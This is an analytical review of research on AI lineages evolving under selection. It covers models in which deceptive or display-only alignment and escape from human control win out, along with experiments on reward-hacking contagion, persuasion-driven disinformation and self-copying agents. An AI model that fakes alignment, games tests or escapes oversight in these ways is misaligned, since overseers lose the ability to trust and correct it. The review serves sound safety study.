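Müller and his colleagues doubt that AI developers will stay in control as long as dog breeders have. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeders selected for traits that didn't help animals escape human control, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them. Manipulation doesn't even require intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any.

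The researchers also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a security system deletes 99 percent of unauthorised AI copies in each round but never detects one variant, which makes up one in a million. If all the variants copy themselves equally fast, the undetected one makes up half the survivors after three rounds. The calculation assumes that unauthorised copies are already multiplying. If a breeder prevented them altogether, there would be none to select from, which is why the researchers want control over AI reproduction to be complete.

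The two sides continued the argument in *PNAS* that July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry grants this in *What Does AI Want?* but replies that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. The comparison is less reassuring for AI because a language model, unlike a dog, might be able to read its developers' selection criteria.

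Boudry also denies that language models really deceive anyone. A moth with false markings is deceptive because the genes for those markings spread when predators fall for them. He argues that a deployed model's spread doesn't depend in this way on whether people believe it. This seems right for a single conversation. But if developers build the next model from the version that users rated highest, a version that misleads users into giving high ratings leaves more descendants, as the moth does.

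He reassures a reader that computer viruses have been in the wild since the 1980s without taking over the internet. This precedent shows that defenders can keep self-copying software in check, but it is weaker evidence about evolution because most computer viruses don't mutate, as he and Friederich note in their paper.

Language models have copied themselves in experiments, in some cases by breaking into other computers. Müller and colleagues cite these results as a possible route into an ecosystem, but accept that evolution did not produce the ability to self-copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI deployments for five things: whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether its changes persist in later instances, how it produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world.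 Under this test, one escaped agent isn't yet an evolving population, but it becomes more dangerous if it can leave modified copies behind. Boudry has doubts about how close the danger is, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### What a breeder's choices reveal

Breeding can mislead someone trying to infer human values more than an ecosystem can. If people have chosen every version of an AI system for years, it is natural to assume that the result reflects what they value. Few people would assume this about the parasitic programs that evolved in Tierra, because no person selected them.

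One problem is that breeders select on what they can measure. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters". Similarly, a developer who wants an obedient AI can select only for obedience during tests. The test score is a proxy for obedience, and by Goodhart's law, selecting for it can make it a less reliable one. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic animals and plants return to the wild, points out that breeding can also change traits that nobody meant to change.

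Competition can also change what breeders select for. A kennel owner might prefer to breed gentle dogs but live in a town where most buyers want fierce ones. She would go out of business if she bred gentle dogs, so she breeds fierce ones. Her dogs are domesticated, and she chose every pair of parents herself, but the dogs don't reflect her preference. They may not reflect the buyers' considered preferences either, if each buyer wants a fierce dog only because the neighbours have one. An AI developer could be in the same position if it lost customers whenever its model was more candid or more cautious than its rivals' models. Its model could have exactly the traits the developer selected for, including some that neither the developer nor its users would endorse.

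## Mathematical models of competing AI lineages

The kennel owner chose every pair of parents, and puppies tend to resemble their parents. A developer whose AI systems design their own successors would have less control, because a successor could differ greatly from the system that designed it. Three mathematical models from 2026 describe lineages, which are lines of descent among AI systems that share inherited traits. In each model, the traits that spread can differ from the ones people wanted.

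### Programs that design their successors

In Harris's model, each program designs successors, and its code determines how likely it is to produce each one. Humans set each program's fitness, which is the computing power its descendants receive. The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, because a self-designing AI is very unlikely to arrive at the same design twice.

Let $y_m(t)$ be the amount of program $m$ running in generation $t$, $f_m$ its fitness, and $Q_{nm}$ the probability that it designs program $n$. Then

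$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t).$$

A program can be very fit and still design poor successors. To measure long-run success, start with one unit of program $n$ and let $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of its descendants after $s$ generations. The *lineage exponent* is

$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

which is the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the long run.

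Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After five generations, A's lineage makes up 68 percent of the total population. B's lineage overtakes it in generation 14 and makes up 96 percent after 50 generations. B's lineage was always going to overtake A's because its descendants have higher fitness, but a developer who kept whichever lineage was larger after five generations would have kept A's.

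### Why fitness need not rise

One would expect selection to at least raise fitness, and the statistician Ronald Fisher proved a version of this for organisms whose offspring are exact copies. In each generation, mean fitness rises by the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness. (This is the Price equation with fitness as the trait and no transmission term.) In the earlier leisure example, half the agents had a fitness of 1.0 and half 1.1. The variance is therefore 0.0025 and the mean 1.05, so mean fitness rises by about 0.0024 in one round.

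The theorem fails once offspring differ enough from their parents. Even in ordinary biology, a genotype with high fitness can lose to a mediocre one if most of its mutants do badly. Harris calculates this for bell-shaped fitness peaks. With two traits, a peak of height 2 that is as wide as a typical mutation gives a long-run growth factor of 0.76, while a peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide gives 0.90. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect, which biologists call "survival of the flattest".

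When programs design their own successors, fitness can fall towards zero. This can happen if every program designs only one kind of successor, which is always a little less fit, because selection then has no alternatives to act on. An intelligent program might design a weaker successor as a necessary step towards a much stronger one, or because it is good at the work that earns computing power but not at designing successors.

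Harris shows that average fitness approaches a finite maximum $f^*$, and almost every program ends up with fitness close to it, if two conditions hold. No program that the lineage can reach may have fitness above $f^*$, and every program must have at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a *locked* copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself.

To see why, let $\eta$ be 0.1 and the maximum fitness 2, and consider all the locked programs with a fitness above 1.9. This group grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation, and its descendants never leave it. The rest of the population grows more slowly, because most of it has a fitness of 1.9 or less. The exceptions are unlocked programs with a fitness between 1.9 and 2, but at least a tenth of their descendants join the group, so those left outside grow by a factor of at most 1.8. The locked group therefore comes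 to make up nearly all of the population. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2, so fitness ends up as close to 2 as one likes.

A developer could approximate locking by always keeping some old versions running unchanged. Under a weaker rule, each program has a probability $\eta$ of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only that long-run growth stays above $\eta f^*$, which is 0.2 in the example, and average fitness may rise and fall forever.

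Locking also guarantees less when fitness has no upper limit. A new program could be so successful that it outweighs every locked copy made before it, and then produce mostly programs with zero fitness. These could make up nearly 90 percent of the next generation, and this could happen repeatedly even as average fitness reached new highs.

### When fitness and usefulness come apart

Harris then extends the model to include the programs' usefulness to humans, writing $\mu(f)$ for the average usefulness of programs with fitness $f$. If $\mu$ is continuous and the two conditions for locking hold, average usefulness approaches $\mu(f^*)$.

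The fittest programs may not be the most useful. Suppose a program with fitness $f$ has usefulness $\mu(f) = f(2-f)$, and the maximum fitness is again 2. As fitness rose from 0 to 2, usefulness would rise from 0 to 1 and then fall back to 0. A developer who checked during the first half of this process would have good evidence that fitter programs were more useful, but the relationship would reverse once fitness passed 1.

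Averages can also hide rare disasters. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, having almost all programs close to the maximum isn't enough. In the model, expected usefulness can then be infinitely bad even while fitness converges perfectly.

Harris next supposes that a program earns computing power partly through real capability and partly by deceiving the humans who evaluate it:

$$f = f_C + f_D.$$

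Successors inherit the two traits independently, so any level of one can occur with any level of the other. Under the same locking conditions, both traits rise to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 1.5 to fitness and deception up to 0.5, the fittest program has the maximum of both and a fitness of 2. An equally capable honest lineage grows by a factor of only 1.5 each generation, so after ten generations the deceptive lineage is almost 18 times as large.

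The independence assumption matters a great deal. If deceiving evaluators took effort away from a program's work, no program could be the best at both working and deceiving, and the fittest program might be honest. But more capable programs may also be better at deceiving people, which would make honesty even rarer.

Harris provisionally advises allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing from misleading a human judge, but they might still find ways to score well without doing the task properly, as Ofria's did in Avida.

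Programs in the model can't communicate, form alliances, respond to what humans do, or combine their code with that of other lineages, all of which real AI systems could do. Gilestro's experiments with language models showed that merging is already possible, so a tree whose branches never rejoin is a considerable simplification.

### Helping humans as insurance

In Harris's model, humans set fitness from outside. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, instead make fitness depend on what AI systems do for people and how people respond. They ask whether selection could favour helpful AI even though helping takes resources an AI could use to copy itself.

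The population consists of AI instances, each using a fixed amount of computing power. Instances in the same lineage share a policy, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting from a few months to a year. The model has these parts:

- *Actions.* An aligned instance provides a service to humans, which costs it a fraction $c$ of the resources it could have used for copying. A self-directed instance uses everything for copying.
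- *Shocks.* In each generation there is a probability $p$ of a failure that hits every instance at once, for example through shared weights or hardware.
- *Restoration.* After a shock, each instance leaves $h_A$ copies by its own means, and $h_H$ more if humans restore it.
- *Targeting accuracy.* Humans restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. At $s = 0.5$ they treat both alike, and at $s = 1$ they make no mistakes.

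Shocks can favor a lineage that mixes the two actions. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example. In 80 percent of generations, only copies that pursued their task reproduce, and in the other 20 percent, only copies that followed a rule of conduct do. A copy that always pursues the task has the best individual odds, but a lineage of such copies dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule. The lineage grows fastest when 80 percent of its copies pursue the task and 20 percent follow the rule, although each copy then has only a 68 percent chance of reproducing.

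In the model with restoration, let $f_A$ be the share of a lineage's instances that act in the aligned way, and let $r = 2s - 1$. A self-directed instance leaves $m$ copies in a normal generation. If humans offer nothing except restoration, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

$$p \log\big[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f_A\, r\, h_H\big] + (1-p)\log\big[m(1 - f_A c)\big].$$

The first logarithm rises with $f_A$, because humans restore more aligned instances after a shock. The second falls, because alignment is costly in normal times. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share that selection favours:

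$$f_A^* = \underbrace{\frac{p}{c}}_{\text{hedge}} - \underbrace{(1-p)\frac{1-s}{r}}_{\text{leakage}} - \underbrace{(1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}}_{\text{substitution}}.$$

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. If $s = 0.5$, selection favours no alignment at all.

The hedge term is the value of alignment as insurance, which is greater when shocks are common and helping is cheap. Leakage is the protection that self-directed instances get for free because humans restore some of them by mistake. Substitution is the protection that the lineage can provide for itself. With a shock probability of 0.02 and an alignment cost of 0.1, the formula gives:

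| Targeting accuracy | Own restoration ÷ human restoration | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 85% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

If humans are less than about 86 percent accurate, the share is zero even if the lineage depends entirely on them. If the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can restore it, the share is zero even when humans never make a mistake.

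Selection favours helping people only if the helper gains a benefit that its competitors don't share. If aligned instances make humanity richer, and humanity then builds more data centres for everyone, self-directed lineages gain as much as aligned ones without making the same sacrifice. Greater reliability can also reduce alignment. If engineers halved the shock probability to 0.01, the best possible share would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, because insurance is worth less when shocks are rare. The fall would come only from the lower shock probability, but an observer might think that the AI systems had come to care less about people.

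Rewards in normal times work much better than rescue after a failure. If humans also give the instances they favour extra copies, equal to a fraction $B$ of their normal output, selection favours complete alignment when $rB \geq c$. At 95 percent accuracy and a cost of $c = 0.1$, a reward of just over 11 percent is enough.

### How the insurance can fail

An AI lineage may become less dependent on humans if it can invest in its own backup systems. Selection then favours either helping humans or building backups, whichever gives more restoration per unit of resources spent. Lo and Zhao find that the favoured share of aligned instances drops to zero as soon as backups are the better investment, with no gradual transition.

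Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, a larger AI population gets less help per instance. If a lineage begins with a twentieth of humans' capacity to restore it, targeting is perfect, and the shock probability and cost are the same as in the table, alignment disappears once the population has grown a little more than fourfold.

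People may also stop targeting, because finding out which systems have been helpful takes effort and those who don't bother may share the benefits. Lo and Zhao treat careful targeting as a heritable human trait and find that selection eliminates it if everyone benefits equally. This is one of the less convincing parts of the model, since a tax-funded agency could do the targeting for everyone, and Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the result.

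Even if some alignment survives, it may be too little to sustain the human population. In the model, aligned activity makes the population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink, so the aligned share must stay above some minimum. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative. The share was high enough in only 2.4 percent of them, or 36.4 percent with normal-time rewards of 20 percent. These results suggest that restoration alone is a weak incentive, but they aren't probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the real parameters.

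The mixed strategy also requires instances of the same lineage to act independently. Copies of a model share weights, so they might all do the same thing. If they do, the lineage can't spread its risks, and selection favours either complete alignment or none. With the same shock probability and cost as before, and no self-restoration, complete alignment requires a targeting accuracy above 99.4 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, the favoured share is zero instead of 0.15.

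### When penalties favour the appearance of alignment

Today humans can do more than withhold repairs, because they decide which systems to deploy and fund. Lo and Zhao therefore consider a penalty $\pi$, the fraction of its copies that an instance loses when an evaluation classifies it as self-directed. The evaluation gets a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases wrong. Leaving out shocks and rewards, they compare four types of AI:

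- The self-directed type accepts the risk of a penalty, and multiplies by $m[1-(1-\epsilon)\pi]$ per generation.
- The compliant type really helps, at a cost $c$, but sometimes suffers a penalty by mistake. It multiplies by $m(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi)$.
- The display type only appears aligned, at a cost $c_D$, and always passes. It multiplies by $m(1-c_D)$.
- The escape type copies itself outside the channels that humans control, at a cost $c_E$, and multiplies by $m(1-c_E)$.

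In their example, helping costs 0.10, display 0.15 and escape 0.20, and the evaluation is wrong 10 percent of the time. Dividing by $m$ gives these growth factors:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Real compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Noncompliant systems can absorb a weaker penalty and still outcompete compliant ones. A stronger penalty hurts compliant systems too, because the evaluation sometimes misjudges them, while display systems have used resources to protect themselves from it. Under a severe penalty, every surviving system would pass the evaluation without helping anyone.

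Better evaluation widens the range of penalties at which compliance wins. If the error rate in this example fell to 5 percent, compliance would win at any penalty above 0.11, however severe. This assumes that appearing aligned is still harder than being aligned. If it were easier, no penalty would make compliance win.

Alignment produced by a penalty may not last after the penalty ends. Suppose AI systems begin copying themselves without human permission, and people then restore aligned and self-directed systems equally often. If alignment reduces a lineage's relative reproduction by 5 percent per generation, and there are 50 AI generations in one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls in that time to about $0.95^{50}$, or 0.077, of its initial value.

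The decline can be much slower if people keep favouring aligned systems. In three simulated cases where they did, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation, although selection would eventually reduce it to between 0.20 and 0.48. The median time to approach those final shares was 12 to 45 human generations. People observing AI systems during the first generation would see mostly aligned behaviour and might credit current incentives for it, when it was left over from controls that had already ended.

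For questions about human values, the model's most serious limit is that it counts AI activity as good for people if it makes the human population grow. Population growth measures evolutionary fitness, and six decades of falling fertility suggest that many people want other things more. The model could count an AI as harmful for helping people have the smaller families they wanted. The results are safest as an account of when AI systems keep providing any service that puts them at some disadvantage. As Brennan and colleagues say of their own model, matching what humans reward amounts to alignment only if humans reward appropriate conduct.

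### Good scores and hidden values

In Lo and Zhao's model, display systems have no information about the evaluation but have a trait that passes it. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studies such traits one belief at a time. Each AI model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a *test signal*, which measures how good it looks in an alignment test, and a *true value*, which measures how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if its test signal is positive and its true value is negative.

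Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness is the average signal of the activated beliefs. Models with higher fitness leave more copies. True value affects copying only through its correlation $\rho$ with the signal.

The simplest simulations had no mutations, and signals and values both followed bell curves. Eicher ran 50 simulations at each level of correlation between signal and value. Final fitness was always between about 0.39 and 0.43. True value rose from −0.03 when the correlation was zero to 0.40 when it was perfect, and the proportion of deceptive beliefs fell from 35 percent to none. A developer who saw only a fitness score of 0.4 could not have told these populations apart.

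A short calculation explains this. If both numbers have an average of zero and the same spread, a belief with signal $a$ has an expected true value of

$$\mathrm{E}(v \mid a) = \rho\, a.$$

Selection raises the average signal to about 0.4 whatever the correlation $\rho$ is, so true value should end up near $0.4\rho$. That gives 0 when $\rho = 0$ and 0.4 when $\rho = 1$, close to what the simulations produced.

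Real beliefs may not be spread so evenly, so Eicher also drew them from three clusters. Benign beliefs had an average signal of 0.7 and an average value of 0.7, neutral ones had a signal of 0.2 and a value of 0.1, and deceptive ones had a signal of 0.7 and a value of −0.7. On average, benign and deceptive beliefs do equally well on the test, and both do better than neutral ones. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the initial beliefs, about 32 percent of the final beliefs were deceptive. The real increase is probably smaller, because the 32 percent also includes beliefs from the other clusters that happened to have a positive signal and a negative value. Average true value fell to about zero when the deceptive cluster supplied 30 percent of the initial beliefs.

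Under strong selection, average fitness reached 0.96 with mutation, compared with 0.70 without it. But when Eicher strengthened selection in the simulations with mutation, average true value fell slightly, from −0.06 to −0.08. Mutation introduced new beliefs, so selection could keep finding ones with higher fitness rather than only choosing among those already present. By then, higher fitness no longer went with higher true value.

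### Changing the test along with the models

Eicher then tried several remedies, comparing each with a baseline that had a fixed test and no mutation. Continually changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value by 0.06 when used alone. Another remedy was to improve the evaluators over time, simulated by gradually raising the correlation between signal and value. This reduced the proportion of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but it also lowered fitness by 0.10. A company that introduced a better test might see its models' scores fall and wrongly conclude that the models had got worse, or go back to the old test.

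The best results came from combining mutation with questions that changed and evaluators that improved. True value rose by 0.12 and the proportion of deceptive beliefs fell by about 9 percentage points. Fitness didn't change significantly, although Eicher concludes that it improved. Mutation seems to help here because it supplies new beliefs for the better test to select. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

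The remedy also assumes that evaluators will improve, which is the hardest part. In the simulation, they improve because the program raises the correlation on a schedule. Real evaluators would have to discover which beliefs do harm in the world, and the simulation doesn't model how they would do this. The simulated beliefs are also simple. Each model has a fixed number of them, they don't interact, and all evaluators judge them in the same way.

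Eicher's results also qualify Harris's advice to use objective tests, because deceptive beliefs spread in Eicher's simulations even though no human judges the tests. This doesn't contradict Harris, since the two define deception differently. For Harris, a program deceives by manipulating human evaluators. For Eicher, a belief is deceptive if it scores better than it deserves, which can happen under any imperfect test. Removing the human judge would therefore remove the reward for manipulating people, but not the reward for beliefs that the test overrates.

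### What a high score establishes

In each of the three models, one factor determines which AI systems spread, and a separate assumption links that factor to what people want. The link is the function $\mu$ in Harris's model, the correlation $\rho$ in Eicher's, and how accurately humans recognise and reward help in Lo and Zhao's. A high score shows that a system is fit under the test that produced it, but not how strong the link is, because selection would have raised the score whether the link was strong or weak.

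More effort at improvement doesn't help if the target is wrong. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves, keep the variant that an evaluator scores highest, and learn from that variant. Suppose a lineage does best when 60 percent of its members take a certain action, but the evaluator's target is 50 percent. A lineage that starts at 40 percent will move to 50 and stay there. Its score from the evaluator rises as fast as it would with a correct target, and generating more variants only makes it reach 50 percent sooner.

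Moving from 40 to 50 percent reduces the growth that the lineage loses from about 8 percent per generation to 2 percent, so early success could persuade a developer that the evaluator was right. A rival lineage that already had the correct behaviour would eventually take over, but with an advantage of only 2 percent it would take about 34 generations to double in size relative to the other.

That correction happens because reproduction in the model depends on real outcomes, not the evaluator's score. If a developer uses that score to decide what to copy, the rival loses. The developer needs a measure of real outcomes that it did not use to choose the systems, such as a follow-up of users months later. In Eicher's simulations, comparing signals with true values for even a modest random sample of beliefs would give an estimate of $\rho$, which test scores alone cannot provide, however many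 there are.

Outside a simulation, a developer has no list of true values to sample from. Harris leaves open what makes a program useful, Lo and Zhao use population growth, and Eicher assigns values at random. None of the models represents what people would endorse after reflection. Following up with users would at least show whether they thought they were better off, though they might judge differently after more thought.

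## Experiments on language models trained or grouped to compete

Eicher chose in advance how closely test scores would track true value. Experiments on real language models don't have to set this relationship beforehand, and can show what changes when success in a competition decides which messages, instructions or strategies survive.

### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

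For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played all 20 people, using a short description of each. In a method called rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou then trained the first model only on the message the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the reasons that audience members gave. Both methods involve selection, because the audience's choice determines which messages the model learns to imitate.

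El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged, with rejection fine-tuning first and text feedback second in the "after" columns:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 / 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 / 2.60 |
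| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 / 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 / 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 / 1.37 |

The largest relative change was in Qwen's disinformation, which rose 188.6 percent, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. The same training reduced Llama's disinformation from 7.78 to 5.53 percent of posts.

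El and Zou report increases in nine out of ten cases, where a case is one model on one kind of harm. Their table supports this, and 18 of 20 results went up if we count the two training methods separately. But when they repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education and income, only 13 of 20 went up. Misrepresentation and populist language rose every time with both audiences. With the second audience, unsafe encouragement and social media disinformation each fell in three of four tests.

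### How far to trust the figures

Some of the increases are tiny. For example, Qwen's 57 percent rise in misrepresentation is about five more pitches out of 1,024. On a simple test that treats messages as independent, only three of the 20 changes with the first audience are more than two standard errors from zero. These are Qwen's two rises in social media disinformation and Llama's fall after text feedback.

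El and Zou's standard deviations come from running the judge three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary with new messages or a new round of training. The untrained models give some idea of this variation. Before training, when neither audience had influenced it, Qwen had a disinformation rate of 1.66 percent in one set of tests and 2.70 percent in the other.

The competitive gains were also small. With the first audience, the best trained model beat its untrained version 57.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no improvement. After training, Qwen won only 50.1 or 50.5 percent of its sales contests, so its extra misrepresentation came with almost no competitive gain.

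The abstract makes the trade-off look more direct than it was. It pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama after text feedback and the rise from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. The sales figures also combine results from two training methods. El and Zou kept these pairings in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

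The judge's definitions are crude too. The judge counts any figure that isn't in the source as disinformation. That rule catches a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a true figure from elsewhere and miss a lie that contained no numbers. When El and Zou checked 20 messages for each kind of harm by hand, they agreed with the judge on 18 of the 20 for each of four kinds and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. It's also debatable whether phrases such as "fight for the people" are harmful, since some voters might endorse them on reflection.

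The simulated audience is a bigger problem. Its members, who include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, can't buy a watch case described as silicone and discover that it's made of something else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications. But the sycophancy of some released chatbots suggests that users also reward things they shouldn't.

El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones. Also comparing them with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from the extra training.

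### Selection that the agents don't know about

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with such a control. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each agent receives. Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an agent whose prompt was rewritten from a successful agent's. The agents never learned the payment rule, their results, or that they could go bankrupt.

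One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent needed to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. The other market ignored mistakes and charged one unit per token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. At the starting average of 309 tokens, an agent lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. In the control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. They ran each version ten times:

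| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Random removal makes the selection term of the Price equation zero on average, leaving only the transmission term. Rewriting alone seems to have made prompts more elaborate and answers more accurate, although ten runs were too few to establish this. Without the random-removal control, one would have credited selection with all of the 57-point improvement in the first market.

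No one paid for wrong answers in the second market, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". A developer who found these prompts in a successful product might infer that customers valued silence, when the market had only made words expensive. Real customers who checked their answers would presumably stop paying, so the danger is greatest where checking is difficult.

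### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Agents can also change without anyone removing the losers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on cheating by AI agents, fixing the design and main analysis of each in advance. The experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, each of which was one session in which a model submitted work. About four-fifths of these sessions used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

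Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

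Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed what the record said about it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Evidently, seeing a cheat showed agents how to do it as well as suggesting that it was allowed. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent of agents cheated if the system had not yet accepted a cheat, compared with 82 percent if it had.

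The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, with one cheater planted in each network. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the final rate was 12 percent.

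Models responded very differently to seeing an accepted cheat. A single one raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent in gpt-4.1 but only from 17 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Selection, imitation or both?

Vaid didn't change any model's weights, and no agent multiplied or disappeared because of its results. If the population is the agents, the selection term is therefore zero and cheating spread entirely by transmission. If the population is the solutions in the shared record, cheating spread by selection, because a faulty test accepted cheats and more agents imitated those than imitated honest code. The answer depends on the choice of population, as it did for the agents who gave up leisure.

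The habit didn't always last. In one experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But a developer could make the habit permanent by training the next model on accepted submissions, which would add the kind of selection that El and Zou studied.

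Bad behavior also seems to spread between agents that trade. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models running competing businesses exchanged 2,583 emails. Of these, 12.6 percent were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one, or when its stock was low. Nobody had prompted the agents to deceive, and more capable models were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails.

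Some work described as evolution is closer to individual learning. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts, review one session, and rewrite their own instructions once. No bidder died out or reproduced. When Qwen agents had no guidance about honesty, their win rate rose from 8 to 44 percent, and the share of their statements containing deception rose from 52 to 68 percent. The client, played by GPT-4o, could judge bidders only by what they said, so lying carried little risk. Agents steered towards honesty could also win, but some made more false claims per session than unguided agents, so their success doesn't show that honesty helps agents win.

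### When competition favours cooperation

Selection among language models can also make them more cooperative. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, games where each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. They instructed every model to maximise its own points, then simulated selection by letting the better-scoring models take a growing share of the population over 1,000 steps.

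They did this for the one-off games and again under three sets of rules. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, hand their decisions to a mediator with a published plan, or sign contracts that paid others for cooperating. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the averages were:

| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
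| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the one-off games, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of them. Under the other rules, the same process made cooperation nearly universal. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own gain, so the cooperation doesn't show that they had come to care about each other.

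*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) studied a repeated two-player dilemma. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. Twelve agents then used these strategies, and the more successful attitudes reproduced until only one was left. When the three attitudes started with equal numbers, cooperation won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and neutrality won most often for the other two.

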